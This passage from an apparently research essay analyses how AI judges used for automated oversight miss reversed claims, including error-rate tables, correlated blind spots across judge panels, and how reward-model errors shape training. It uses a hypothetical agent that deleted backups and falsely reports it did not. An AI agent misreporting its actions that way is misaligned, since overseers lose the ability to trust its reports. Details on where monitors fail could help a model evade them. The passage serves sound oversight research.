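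That result may not carry over to factual reversals. The task was creative writing, and the two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned to judge. The reference judge that rated the policies also answered immediately, which may have favoured judges of the same kind. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

Some of the disagreement arises because best-of-N depends only on which answer ranks first, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are and on which answers the policy writes. Accuracy on reversal pairs would therefore probably predict best-of-N results better than it predicts training outcomes. For training, the score gap between an answer and its reversal, relative to the effect of style and measured on the policy's own answers, should be more informative than pair accuracy.

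### Misses and false alarms in oversight

In automated oversight, a judge's verdict determines which outputs a person examines. Suppose AI agents write 10,000 reports on their work, and 1% of them reverse an important claim, as when an agent that deleted the backups writes "I did not delete the backups." Suppose also that the judge catches half of the reversals and wrongly flags 2% of the accurate reports.

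| Report | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reversed | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Accurate | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All | 248 | 9,752 | 10,000 |

Only a fifth of the 248 flagged reports contain a reversal. The judge is still useful, because a person can find half of the reversals by reading 248 reports instead of 10,000. But a pass is weak reassurance, because it only lowers the chance that a report contains a reversal from 1% to 0.5%.

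Missed reversals are also hard to count. An overseer who checked 500 of the passed reports at random would find between two and three reversals on average, and none about 8% of the time. Planting known reversals among the reports gives a faster estimate of the miss rate, if the planted ones resemble those agents write.

The judge's 198 false alarms can also do harm if its verdicts go back to the agents as feedback. In Kumar and colleagues' revision experiment, models that received wrong complaints from a judge then broke requirements they had already met.

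### Several judges with the same blind spot

One response is to add judges and flag a report if any of them objects. If a second judge has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, misses fall from 50 to 25, but alarms rise from 248 to 467, of which about one in six is real.

The gain almost disappears if the judges miss many of the same reversals. Suppose 40 of the 100 reversals depend on facts that no judge has learned, and each judge catches 50 of the other 60. One judge still misses 50. Two judges together miss about 42. Adding more judges can't bring the misses below 40, but it may keep increasing the false alarms.

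Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

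$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or with other established methods, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

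The task is close to checking a claim against its source, but the shared errors were often false alarms, in which judges reported a contradiction where there was none. About half of the wrong answers on those 51 pairs were "contradiction", although that was the correct answer for only 16.5% of all pairs. A panel like this might share false alarms more than missed reversals. People also disagreed about many of the pairs, so judges' errors may overlap less on plain reversals.

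A panel is more useful if its members have different information. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, giving a judge the source document improved its accuracy far more than switching to a more expensive model. So a second judge with the deletion log would probably catch more false reports about backups than eight more judges with only the report.

### How often a policy writes opposites

One could object that minimal pairs exaggerate the danger, because a policy seldom writes an answer and its near-identical opposite. A proof by Shang and colleagues supports part of this objection. Suppose two reward functions disagree only about a set of answers that the policy initially gives with a total probability of $p$. Two simplified policies trained on them stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other up to time $T$ if

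$$p \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest disagreement and $B$ limits the size of the numbers that describe each answer. Misjudging very rare answers therefore does little harm at first. But the probability that the guarantee allows shrinks exponentially as training continues, so it offers little protection in a long run.

The objection also assumes that the two answers are nearly identical, but harm doesn't require that. Suppose a policy gives ten differently worded answers, nine advising against taking sildenafil with nitroglycerin and one recommending it. An evaluator that gives no weight to the advice will rank them by style, length or coherence. This could still favor the correct answers if wrong answers tend to be worse in other ways too, but it fails when the wrong answer is better written.

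Developers can measure how often a policy gives opposite answers to the same prompt by sampling 100 answers to each prompt, sorting them by their central claim and counting the prompts with answers on both sides. This matters because the policy can learn from a comparison only if a group contains both kinds of answer. With eight answers per group, that happens in 57% of groups if 10% of answers are reversed, but in only 0.8% if one answer in a thousand is. Developers should repeat the count during training, since training with an evaluator that prefers reversed answers makes them more common.

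Researchers can calculate the starting odds in the KL formula for a pair of near-identical opposites without sampling. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so they can delete the "not" from one of the policy's own answers and take the ratio of the two versions' probabilities. This ratio understates the risk from the reversed claim as a whole, because the policy can express the same bad advice in many other ways.

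A benchmark could weight each test pair by its probability under the policy, but this did not consistently improve predictions of policy quality when Shang and colleagues tried it on ordinary preference data. Ignoring ranking errors when the worse answer scored below the policy's average score usually improved them. A reversed answer that scores below that average should rarely become more probable during training, even if the evaluator ranks it above the compliant answer.

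The most direct test would be to train two policies from the same starting point, using evaluators that differ only in their sensitivity to reversals, and then count the reversed answers each policy writes. Shen and colleagues came closest to this with their chatbots, but they measured general usefulness and factual accuracy, not reversals.
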